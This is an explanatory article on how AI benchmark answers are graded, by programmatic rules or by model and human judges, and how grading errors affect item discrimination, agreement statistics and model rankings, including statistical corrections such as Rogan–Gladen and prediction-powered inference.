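# Automatic scoring and judged scoring of AI benchmark answers: effects on the reliability of questions and rankings

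## How benchmark answers are graded and what reliability means

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to several models to compare them. An item is one question or task together with whatever is needed to score it. A grader, which may be a rule, a program, a person or another model, marks each answer. A model's score is usually the share of items it got right or its average mark, and a leaderboard ranks the models by that score.

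Programmatic graders are fixed programs that compare strings, do algebra or run tests. Judges are models, or sometimes people, that assess an answer using their own judgement. The usual advice is to prefer programmatic graders. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists code-based grading first in its documentation and calls it "fastest and most reliable". Whether that is true depends on whether "reliable" means giving the same verdict every time or giving the right one, which are separate properties.

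### One question, six gradings

A short benchmark item might be "A train travels 150 km in 2 hours and then 90 km in 1.5 hours. What is its average speed over the whole journey?" The train covers 240 km in 3.5 hours, so the answer is 480/7 km/h, or about 68.57. A common mistake is to average the two speeds, 75 and 60, which gives 67.5. Suppose a model solves the problem correctly and ends its response with "about 68.6 km/h".

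In a multiple-choice version, the item's writer supplies four options, say 60, 67.5, 68.6 and 75, and the grader checks whether the model picked the third. This format requires plausible wrong options and an answer key, the reference answer against which the grader scores responses (here just a letter). The most important wrong option is 67.5, because with an implausible number in its place, a model that cannot do the problem would have a better chance of picking the right letter.

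Exact match scoring doesn't use answer options. It compares the model's final answer with the key character by character, usually after removing spaces and units and ignoring capitalization. If the key is 68.57, it marks both 68.6 and 480/7 wrong, even though 480/7 is the exact value.

A checking program handles that case better. For mathematics, it parses the answer and the key and tests whether they are equal, so 960/14 passes against a key of 480/7. Whether 68.6 passes depends on the tolerance set in the program. For code, unit tests run the submitted program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones.

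In reference matching, a grading model receives the question, the key and the free-form answer, and decides whether the answer means the same as the key. It would very likely accept "about 68.6 km/h". The task is narrow because the key already contains the solution and the model only has to recognise it.

In pointwise judging, a judge scores one answer at a time, often with a rubric, which is a written list of criteria or a described scale. A rubric for the train question might award one point each for adding the distances, adding the times, dividing, and explaining why averaging the two speeds fails. This method doesn't strictly need an answer key, but somebody has to decide what a good answer contains and what each part is worth.

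In pairwise judging, a judge or a member of the public sees two models' responses side by side and picks the better one. If both give the same final answer, such as 68.6, the choice depends on clarity, length or tone. The verdict only ranks the two responses, and both could be wrong.

### Human choices inside the rules

Like the last three methods, the first three involve human judgement. Someone works out the answer key and can get it wrong. Someone also chooses the inputs for the unit tests. When a model replies in free text, someone has to write the rule that extracts its answer before the answer can be compared with anything.

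The rule used to extract the final answer from a response can greatly change a model's score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, and scored the same output with three extraction rules. Taking the last number in the response gave an accuracy of 90.37%. Taking the number after a marker of four hash signs gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which looked for answer phrases and equals signs, gave 54.59%. Each rule would give the same score if it were run again on the same output.

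Multiple-choice answers can also be hard to extract, because a model that reasons at length may mention several letters before settling on one. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) compared five extraction rules on five reasoning models and found that the scores depended significantly on the rule. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes using a series of text patterns to find the chosen letter, then having a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the response too. The model's reading takes precedence, so scoring that looks purely rule-based can depend on a language model.

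Setting a threshold also requires human judgement. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a test of models on Indian financial regulation, one stage of the matching rule accepts an answer if its word overlap with the key reaches 0.72. The researchers chose 0.72 by inspecting 20 borderline cases, then checked it against 0.65 and 0.80. This is a reasonable method, but it applies a human opinion about 20 answers to all of them. With a rule, people make their judgement once, in advance, whereas a judge makes a new one for every answer.

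### Repeatable and right

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement would give the same result if repeated with other items, graders or runs. Validity is the degree to which a score measures what its users take it to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are consistent but wrong.

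Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes such a grader in CORE-Bench, a benchmark where AI agents try to reproduce the computed results of published research. The answer key for one question was 96.124991…, and the grader rejected "96.12" and would have done so every time. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the benchmark. Its score rose to 95% after a researcher found this fault and several others, and after a switch to less restrictive software around the model. Anthropic does not report how much of the 53-point gain came from fixing the rigid grading.

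A consistent error can also favour some models over others. The same article reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found tasks in its own benchmark where the instructions were to reach a stated score, but the grader passed only agents that exceeded it. Models that followed the instructions therefore scored lower on these tasks than models that ignored them.

Judges can be repeatably wrong as well. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models scoring essays, found each judge precise but off in a direction of its own, so that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". Asking the same judge ten times and averaging gives a steadier number, and the number is still too generous or too harsh. (The reference scores in that audit are not free of error either, which leaves some doubt about the exact size of the biases.)

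The internal-consistency coefficient, a popular statistic that measures how far the lines of a checklist agree about which answers are better, mostly reflects how much the answers vary in quality, so it cannot replace checking a grader's verdicts. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) reports a test using short science answers built to contain or omit each of ten specified claims, so that the correct verdict on every claim was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers. On the 180 with usable verdicts, it erred on 4.72% of the claims, nearly always by being too lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the claims that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Yet the coefficient was almost the same for the judge's verdicts (0.522) as for the error-free ones (0.523). In simulations that held the judge's error rate constant, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68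 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality.

Checking whether a grader is right therefore requires answers whose correct marks are known independently. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to compare automated scoring with human judgements on a representative sample. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which represents nine countries and the European Union. It also warns that automating grading pushes benchmark designers towards whatever a machine can easily score, which may not be what they wanted to know. The warning applies most strongly to rule-based scoring.

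Even flawless grading does not guarantee validity. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose items come from a popular tutorial site, so the models trained on that site score highest. The rankings barely change between runs, but they measure memorization instead of coding ability.

### Why a score changes when someone measures again

A model's score depends partly on which questions the benchmark includes. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of 100 true-or-false questions on which model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. Even if neither model had any randomness, a different draw of 100 questions would typically shift A's total by about five, since the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. B's lead of two is well within that variation. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that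 two models scoring around 50% must differ by about 11 percentage points for the gap to be statistically significant if one compares only their totals. Comparing them item by item and averaging over repeated runs lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

Repeated runs help because a model's answers vary randomly. A language model samples each word from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how likely it is to pick less probable words. Setting the temperature to zero removes much of the variation, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that some remains, for reasons such as how a provider batches requests. Wang found that when two models answer the same items, the models' randomness usually contributes more noise than the selection of items does.

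The grader may be random too. A string match always gives the same verdict on the same text, but a judge is a language model that samples its words, so its verdict can vary. Evaluators can control much of this variation through the judge's temperature setting. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the chosen temperature accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation across repeat gradings, but it changed each judge's overall severity by at most 9 points on a scale of 1,000.

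One judge may be stricter than another, either with all models or with particular ones, and rerunning the same judge will not reveal this. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated the size of this effect on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using three judges and 141 responses. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score, and their disagreements over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Random variation between repeat gradings contributed less than 0.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that needs no judge, differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance.

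The contrast is suggestive, but it is not a clean test of judged against rule-based scoring, because the two benchmarks differ in subject matter and averaging over three judges removes far less variation than averaging over 141 responses. Rule-based scores can also depend on the grader. Verma's three extractors each acted as a grader, and swapping one for another changed the score by as much as 36 points.

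### Item discrimination

A good item separates strong models from weak ones. Item discrimination measures this as the correlation, across models, between the score on the item and the total score on all the remaining items:

r = corr(score on the item, total score on the other items)

This correlation runs from −1 to 1. The total excludes the item itself, because otherwise the item would be partly correlated with itself. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) computed it for 567 MMLU items from the results of 66 models. One item reached 0.84, so models that did well on the other items nearly always got it right. Two others were near zero or below, and some of the better models did worse on them than weaker ones.

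A wrong answer key produces that pattern, because models that know the answer are marked wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used correlations of this kind to flag suspect items in nine benchmarks, and expert reviewers found evident flaws in up to 84% of the flagged items. Ambiguous wording, incorrect keys and improper grading can all make an item invalid. Low discrimination does not show which fault an item has, and some items with low discrimination have none. A sound item may discriminate poorly because it tests a skill that the rest of the benchmark does not, or because every model gets it right, which leaves no variation to correlate with anything.

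### Cohen's kappa

To compare two graders, the obvious measure is the share of answers on which they agree. It misleads when nearly all the answers deserve the same verdict. Suppose two graders mark the same 100 answers:

| | Grader 2 accepts | Grader 2 rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 accepts | 91 | 4 | 95 |
| Grader 1 rejects | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

They agree on 92 answers out of 100, which sounds excellent. But each grader accepts 95% of everything. Two graders who accepted 95% of answers at random, without reading them, would both accept 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time and both reject 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, for an agreement of 90.5%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the graders actually fill:

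κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 0.16 is poor. It is this low because each grader in the table rejected five answers, and they had only one of those in common. Real data can be just as lopsided. In Messing's safety data, 94% of the responses were safe, and the judges' disagreements were concentrated in the other 6%.

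The meaning of a kappa depends on what it compares. Kappa between two runs of one judge measures repeatability, while kappa between a judge and qualified experts is evidence of whether the judge is right, to the extent that the experts are. Two judges can have a high kappa just because they share a bias, such as scoring long answers higher.

### Kendall's tau

The corresponding measure for rankings is Kendall's tau. Suppose one grader ranks five models A, B, C, D, E, from best to worst, and another ranks them A, C, B, E, D. Five models make ten pairs. The two rankings put eight of the pairs in the same order and disagree about two, B with C and D with E. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the number of pairs:

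τ = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6

Tau ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly reversed ones. With only five models, swapping two neighbours changes tau by 0.2, so it moves in coarse steps. Tau also gives every pair the same weight. If the second grader had instead produced B, C, A, D, E, the graders would disagree on the order of A and B and of A and C, and tau would again be 0.6, although the best model would have dropped to third place.

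## How a grading error weakens a question and shifts a ranking

When an answer can only be right or wrong, a grader can err by rejecting a correct answer or accepting a wrong one. Sensitivity (se) is the share of correct answers that a grader accepts, and specificity (sp) is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Sensitivity falls when a string match rejects 480/7 because the key is 68.57, and specificity falls when a judge accepts a fluent but mistaken solution. Programs, people and models all have both rates as graders, so the same algebra applies to each.

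Suppose a model truly answers a share p of the items correctly. Its observed score q has two parts, the correct answers that the grader accepts and the wrong ones that slip through:

q = se × p + (1 − sp) × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms in p gives a straight line:

q = (1 − sp) + J × p, where J = se + sp − 1

Statisticians call J Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge that accepts nearly every answer can look accurate when the model is usually correct. Both J and Cohen's kappa reveal this problem, and J is 0 for a judge that accepts every answer.

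### Errors that are equal for all models

Take a grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90. Model A truly gets 80% of the items right and model B gets 76%. Their expected scores are:

A: 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 78.0%

B: 0.95 × 0.76 + 0.10 × 0.24 = 74.6%

The true gap of 4 points shrinks to 3.4, which is 4 × J with J = 0.85. As long as both rates are the same for every model and J is above zero, all gaps shrink by this factor and the expected order stays correct. A smaller gap is harder to tell from noise, so in this example a benchmark would need about 46% more items to detect it with the same confidence.

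*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect grader inflates the scores of models below a certain true accuracy and deflates the scores of models above it. That threshold is (1 − sp) / (2 − se − sp), which is two thirds for the grader above.

Some wrong answer keys are harmless in the same way. Suppose 5% of the keys in a free-response benchmark are wrong, and no model gives any of the wrong answers in those keys. If each model is as accurate on those items as on the rest, the sensitivity is 0.95 for all of them, every score falls by a twentieth, and the ranking stays the same. A model that had memorised the published answers would be an exception, because it would match the wrong keys too.

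### Errors that differ between models

Now suppose the grader treats the two models differently. It rejects 95% of wrong answers from both, but accepts only 88% of A's correct answers and 97% of B's. This could happen, for example, if A writes its final answers in a form that the extraction rule often misses.

A: 0.88 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 71.4%

B: 0.97 × 0.76 + 0.05 × 0.24 = 74.9%

The weaker model now leads by 3.5 points. The gap between any two scores splits into three parts:

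q_A − q_B = J_B × (p_A − p_B) + p_A × (se_A − se_B) − (1 − p_A) × (sp_A − sp_B)

The true gap, multiplied by B's J of 0.92, contributes 3.7 points in A's favour, but the difference in sensitivity lowers A's score relative to B's by 0.80 × 9 = 7.2 points. A difference in sensitivity of only 4.6 points would have been enough to erase A's lead. The weights p_A and 1 − p_A determine which grading errors matter more. On a benchmark where models get 80% right, a difference in how often the grader rejects their correct answers distorts the comparison four times as much as an equal difference in how often it accepts their wrong ones. On a benchmark where they get 20% right, the difference in accepting wrong answers has four times the effect.

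Adding items does not help, because the measured gap settles closer to −3.5 points instead of +4. If the two models' results are independent, B comes out ahead on about 71% of possible 100-item benchmarks, 96% of 1,000-item benchmarks and practically all 10,000-item ones. A confidence interval computed from the scores would also shrink, making the wrong order look well established. Stanford AIMS Lab makes the same point about disagreement between graders in general, which extra items do not reduce.

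A judge model's own mistakes can lead it to score better models lower. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) considers a judge that has no answer key and scores other models against its own answers to two-option questions. Suppose each tested model is right wherever the judge is right, and also on some questions the judge gets wrong. Each of these extra correct answers contradicts the judge and counts as an error, so better models score lower and the whole ranking is reversed. The paper illustrates this on MMLU with answers from GPT-4, which was 84% accurate, and artificial models made by correcting some of Claude Sonnet's mistakes. Real models fit this assumption less neatly. When Llama 3 70B supplied the labels for ten leading models of mid-2024, the order was badly scrambled but not reversed.

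Dorner and colleagues also worked out when a high agreement rate guarantees that two models are ranked in the right order. If a judge agrees with the correct grade on a share r of a model's answers, its errors could still all raise the score or all lower it, shifting it by up to 1 − r. Two models' scores could shift in opposite directions, so the order is guaranteed only if the gap between them is larger than 2(1 − r). At 90% agreement, that means a gap of more than 20 points. For leading models two points apart, the judge would need more than 99% agreement on each of them. This is a worst case, and real errors partly cancel, but we can't tell how much from the agreement rate alone.

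Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured unequal error rates on real answers. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice successor to MMLU. Fiedler removed the final answer letter from each response and asked two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The benchmark's answer key provided the true accuracies. In biology, Gemma 3 was right on 76.6% of the test questions and Qwen 2.5 on 71.8%. Mistral Large accepted 74.6% of Gemma 3's correct responses and 98.8% of Qwen 2.5's. Its raw verdicts gave Gemma 3 a score of 69.9% and Qwen 2.5 a score of 82.6%, turning Gemma 3's true lead of 4.8 points into a deficit of 12.7. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the deficit was 11.5 points.

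Some of this gap may come from what the judge was asked to do rather than from bad grading. A response with the right letter but thin reasoning counts as correct under the answer key, but a judge following its instructions could fairly reject it. Such rejections would still make the verdicts less reliable as a measure of accuracy.

In other subjects, the errors sometimes cancelled. Mistral Large greatly overrated both models in law, but by nearly equal amounts, so its raw gap of 2.5 points was almost exactly the true 2.6. In mathematics, however, both judges put Qwen ahead by about 4 points, with confidence intervals that excluded a tie, when the models were actually 0.3 points apart. A raw gap can therefore be right by luck, and the raw scores alone don't show when it is.

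### What random errors do to an item

Grading errors also weaken single items. Here p stands for the share of models that truly answer one item correctly, and r for the item's discrimination under perfect grading, that is, its correlation with the total on the other items. With errors, the observed discrimination is:

observed r = J × r × √( p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)) )

The probability of acceptance is higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one by exactly J = se − (1 − sp), so the covariance between the item and the total shrinks by the factor J. Grading errors also change the item's standard deviation from √(p(1 − p)) to √(q(1 − q)), and dividing the covariance by the new standard deviation gives the square root in the formula. Errors on the other items weaken the correlation a little further, although random errors largely average out over hundreds of items.

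With se = sp = 0.9 and an original discrimination of 0.40, an item that half the models solve drops to 0.32. An item that 90% of them solve drops to 0.25. Few models fail the easier item, so a handful of wrongful rejections makes up a large part of the apparent failures. The kind of error matters as well, as these values show for an item that starts at 0.40:

| Grader | 10% of models solve the item | 50% solve it | 90% solve it |
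|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 10% of correct answers, accepts 10% of wrong ones | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers, accepts no wrong ones | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Accepts all correct answers and 20% of wrong ones | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

All three graders have the same J of 0.8, but an over-strict rule does the most harm on easy items and an over-lenient judge does the most harm on hard ones. New benchmarks tend to consist of hard items, so leniency is the more harmful fault there.

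The formula assumes that a correct answer is equally likely to be misgraded whether a strong or a weak model wrote it, and that the same is true of a wrong answer. This assumption fails if stronger models write longer or more unusual correct answers and a rigid checker rejects more of them, which lowers discrimination below the formula's value. It also fails if stronger models write more persuasive wrong answers and a judge accepts more of them. The item then appears to discriminate better than it should even though the grading is worse, so high discrimination does not prove that the grading is correct.

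A wrong answer key errs the same way on every run, so it can do more than weaken an item. Imagine a four-option item that 60% of models can answer, with the key pointing to one of the wrong options, and with the other 40% of models spread evenly over the three wrong options. The grader accepts none of the correct answers and a third of the wrong ones, so se = 0, sp = 2/3 and J = −1/3. An item with a discrimination of 0.40 now shows −0.19. Random errors alone can only pull discrimination towards zero as long as J stays positive, which makes a clearly negative value a useful warning sign. (A wrong key in a free-response item may give no such sign, since every model may simply fail it.)

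*CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a method for assembling lists of grading criteria, automatically discards every criterion that models become less likely to satisfy as their estimated ability rises, because such a criterion adds noise to the ranking instead of information. This removes reversed criteria, but it cannot detect criteria that random errors have only weakened.

### Undoing the bias

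If the error rates are known, the straight line can be solved for the true accuracy:

p = (q + sp − 1) / J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the equal-error example, it corrects A's score of 78.0% to (0.78 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.85 = 80%. The correction requires a grader that does better than guessing, a condition that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states. At J = 0, the formula divides by zero.

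In practice nobody knows the error rates in advance. Lee and colleagues estimate them from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have graded, treating the human verdicts as the truth. The variance of the corrected score is then approximately:

[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + p² × se(1 − se)/m₁ ] / J²

Here n is the number of answers that only the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the calibration set. Having the judge grade more answers shrinks only the term containing n. For a judge with se = 0.9 and sp = 0.7 and a raw score of 30%, Lee and colleagues calculate that a 95% interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200 human-labelled answers, even if the judge grades an unlimited number. Dividing by J² multiplies the variance by 1.4 when J is 0.85, by 4 when J is 0.5 and by 25 when J is 0.2.

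Rankings add a further difficulty. An evaluator who applies one pair of error rates to all models stretches every gap by the same factor, so the correction cannot change their order. It makes the scores more accurate if the errors really are equal, but then the order was right in expectation anyway. If they are not equal, the correction magnifies the mistake. Using B's rates on A in the reversed example gives A a corrected score of (0.714 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.92 = 72.2%, while B's comes out at its true 76%. The false lead has grown from 3.5 points to 3.8. Fiedler gives the resulting bias as:

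bias in A's score = [ p_A × (se_A − se_B) − (1 − p_A) × (sp_A − sp_B) ] / J_B

Dividing by J_B causes serious problems when the judge is poor. In the biology comparison, the true gap was +4.8 points. Applying the error rates measured on Qwen to both models moved Fiedler's estimate from −12.7 points to −33.0 with Mistral Large as judge, and from −11.5 to −21.8 with Gemma 4. Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the confident error but left an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 with Mistral Large, because that judge's J on Gemma 3's answers was only 0.09. Fiedler recommends that evaluators report J for each model, and the difference in J between models, before trusting a corrected comparison.

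Researchers sometimes use error rates measured on one set of data to correct results on another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI reviews of scientific papers, used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs drawn from different reviewers were similar. On 164 calibration pairs, the model had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, which gives a J of 0.84. The researchers then used these rates to correct the results for 65,704 pairs, including pairs from two human reviewers, which the calibration set did not contain. They call it plausible but untested that the rates apply to those pairs. The high J limits how much the correction amplifies errors, but it is not evidence that the rates apply.

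Even with separate calibration for each model, the added variance can outweigh the bias it removes. Lee and colleagues tested this on six chat models from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two responses. They took the order by human votes as the truth, estimated the judge's errors from 10% of the human-labelled comparisons and ranked the models on the rest, over 100 random splits:

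| Judge | Full order correct, raw verdicts | Full order correct, corrected | Kendall's tau, raw | Kendall's tau, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 37% | 0.867 | 0.891 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 40% | 0.876 | 0.900 |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% | 0.981 | 0.915 |
| GPT-4.1, 40% of comparisons used for calibration | 61% | 75% | 0.948 | 0.967 |

Six models make 15 pairs, so a tau of 0.867 corresponds to one swapped pair. Gemini 3 Flash made an error of that size in split after split, which is consistent with a stable bias. GPT-4.1's raw verdicts already ranked the models mostly correctly, and a correction estimated from few labels added noise to that ranking. With four times as many labels, the correction improved GPT-4.1's ranking too.

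### Prediction-powered inference

A newer family of methods does not require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures the judge's average error on a small human-labelled sample and subtracts it from the judge's average on a large sample. Suppose a judge accepts 78% of a model's answers to 5,000 questions. On 200 other answers from the same model, people accept 80% and the judge accepts 77%. The judge's score on this smaller sample is 3 points too low, so the corrected estimate is 78 + 3 = 81%.

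A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the sample)

With λ = 1 this gives the same 81%, and with λ = 0 it gives the human average of 80%. The method uses the λ that minimises the variance. When the judge is close to guessing, the best λ is close to 0 and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. The Rogan–Gladen formula becomes very unstable in this case because it divides by a J close to 0.

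*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction for any imperfect judge that beats guessing. The paper then compares the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. Each pairing had 414 to 494 votes, and a random tenth of them served as the labelled sample. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide on average and contained the true win rate about as often as they should. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which is nearly the whole range. In some cases, intervals from raw verdicts missed the true win rate in all 1,000 random splits. The judges' quality also depended on the models they compared. GPT-5.2, for example, had a J of 0.46 when comparing Claude with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.14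 when comparing Claude with Qwen3-235B.

The two approaches fail under different conditions. Prediction-powered inference needs human labels for a random sample of the same model's answers, so each new model requires new labels. Lee and colleagues chose the older Rogan–Gladen correction because it works even when the calibration set has a different share of correct answers, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. In their simulation, the judge had se = 0.9 and sp = 0.7, and the model's true accuracy was 50%. If only 25% of the calibration answers were correct, basic prediction-powered inference would give an estimate of 40%, while Rogan–Gladen would still give 50%.

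The evidence favours using fresh labels for each model in a comparison. In Fiedler's tests, PPI++ estimated the gap in mathematics, a near-tie, to be within a point of zero, and it correctly showed Gemma 3 ahead in biology. But it put that biology lead at 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8, and most of its intervals excluded the true value. Fiedler randomly split the questions into labelled and unlabelled sets only once, so chance may explain part of the overestimate.

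Other 2026 work concerns how to allocate human labels. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes that an LLM judge score every answer and people score a subsample, with more human ratings for the kinds of answer on which the judge's scores predict human ratings poorly. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the approach from single scores to whole rankings, for the case where the evaluator chooses the next pair of models to compare based on earlier votes.

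### How much human labelling a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues found a simple limit. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones on a model's answers. Even with unlimited judging, the best unbiased method is worth no more than multiplying the number of human labels by:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

For right-or-wrong verdicts, ρ equals J × √( p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)) ), which is also the factor by which grading errors weaken an item's discrimination. A judge with se = sp = 0.9 has a ρ of 0.80 on a model that gets half the items right, which makes each human label as informative as 2.8 labels without the judge. On a model that gets 90% right, ρ is 0.62 and each label is as informative as only 1.6.

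The main theorem shows that if the judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it evaluates, the multiplier cannot exceed 2, so the judge can save at most half of the labels. This case matters most for new models. In experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, savings were larger only when the strongest models of the time judged much weaker ones.

The Rogan–Gladen correction can do worse than ignoring the judge and averaging the human labels. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must exceed 85.4% on both before the correction can help, and at 90% it helps only for models with a true accuracy between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the correction to help, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another chat benchmark.

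In large samples, PPI++ with the best λ never does worse than the human labels alone, but with current judges of human preference the gain can be small. In Chen, Lu and colleagues' test, the labelled tenth was 41 to 49 votes per pairing. By the usual formula, those votes alone would give a 90% interval about 25 points wide for a win rate near one half, so the judges' verdicts on the other 90% of the comparisons seem to have added very little. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched the human choice in 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons between chat models. If its errors were evenly balanced between the two sides, ρ² would be about 0.13, and an unlimited supply of its verdicts would improve precision only as much as about 16% more human votes. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to predict where the judge will agree with people, and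 used the judge's verdicts only on those comparisons.

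## Fifteen benchmarks compared question by question

If rule-based scoring produces better questions, benchmarks that use it should contain fewer questions that a weak model gets right and a strong one gets wrong. *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 popular benchmarks on a measure of such reversals. It reported that benchmarks with "objective evaluation criteria" consistently did better, and it advises benchmark developers to prefer those criteria. The data cannot support the claim, because all 15 benchmarks appear to have fixed answers or fixed checks and because the measure depends heavily on a benchmark's difficulty.

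### Counting inversions

The study covers 11 models from four families: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 in three sizes each, and Llama 3.1 in two. Qian and colleagues assume that the larger model of a family is the stronger one, and their results support this. The four families contain ten pairs of models, giving 150 comparisons over 15 benchmarks. The larger model scored higher in 149 of them and tied in the other.

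An inversion is a case in which the weaker model of a pair gets an item right and the stronger one gets it wrong. Each item gives ten chances for one, so:

inversion rate = inversions / (10 × number of items)

CAD = exp(−12 × inversion rate)

CAD stands for "capability alignment deviation", although a higher value means fewer deviations. A benchmark with no inversions gets 1, an inversion rate of 5% gives 0.55 and a rate of 10% gives 0.30. The factor of 12 spreads the results over a convenient range without changing their order.

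Inversions make a ranking noisier. Suppose a strong model leads a weak one by 5 points on 1,000 items. If 1% of the items are inversions, the strong model alone succeeds on 6%, and the standard error of the lead is about 0.8 points. If 10% are inversions, the strong model alone succeeds on 15%, and the standard error is about 1.6 points. A benchmark with 10% inversions would need 3.7 times as many items as one with 1% to measure the same lead with the same precision.

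The table gives the published CAD scores and the inversion rates they imply. The last column shows the inversion rate expected from the models' accuracies alone, calculated as explained below.

| Benchmark | Subject | CAD | Inversion rate | Rate expected from accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 0.87 | 1.2% | 5.5% |
| AIME 2024 | Competition maths | 0.85 | 1.4% | 7.1% |
| BBH | Mixed reasoning | 0.66 | 3.5% | 8.3% |
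| IFEval | Following instructions | 0.63 | 3.9% | 10.8% |
| MATH-500 | Competition maths | 0.62 | 4.0% | 13.4% |
| DROP | Reading comprehension | 0.61 | 4.1% | 12.5% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad problems | 0.61 | 4.1% | 7.2% |
| OmniMath | Olympiad maths | 0.61 | 4.1% | 6.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | Common sense | 0.57 | 4.7% | 11.4% |
| EQ-Bench | Emotional intelligence | 0.53 | 5.3% | 11.8% |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 0.51 | 5.6% | 13.5% |
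| AMC 2022–24 | Competition maths | 0.46 | 6.5% | 16.7% |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level knowledge | 0.43 | 7.0% | 12.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 0.36 | 8.5% | 14.3% |
| SIQA | Social situations | 0.23 | 12.2% | 19.9% |

### The missing judged group

Qian and colleagues scored every benchmark by exact match or by running a program, and left judged evaluation to future work. They don't list which benchmarks they consider objective. ARC is at the top of the table and SuperGPQA and SIQA are near the bottom, though all three are multiple-choice tests. AIME and AMC, both contests from the Mathematical Association of America, score 0.85 and 0.46. IFEval and IFBench, which both use programs to check whether a response obeys instructions such as a word limit, score 0.63 and 0.51.

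OmniMath may be the only one of the fifteen benchmarks that was graded by a model. EQ-Bench in its original form needs no judge, because it asks a model to rate the strength of characters' emotions and a formula compares the ratings with reference values. OmniMath's creators released a model to match answers with references, but Qian and colleagues ran their tests in EvalScope, an open-source evaluation toolkit, and do not specify how it graded each benchmark. OmniMath had the same CAD as OlympiadBench, and the two ranked the models almost identically, with a Kendall's tau of 0.99.

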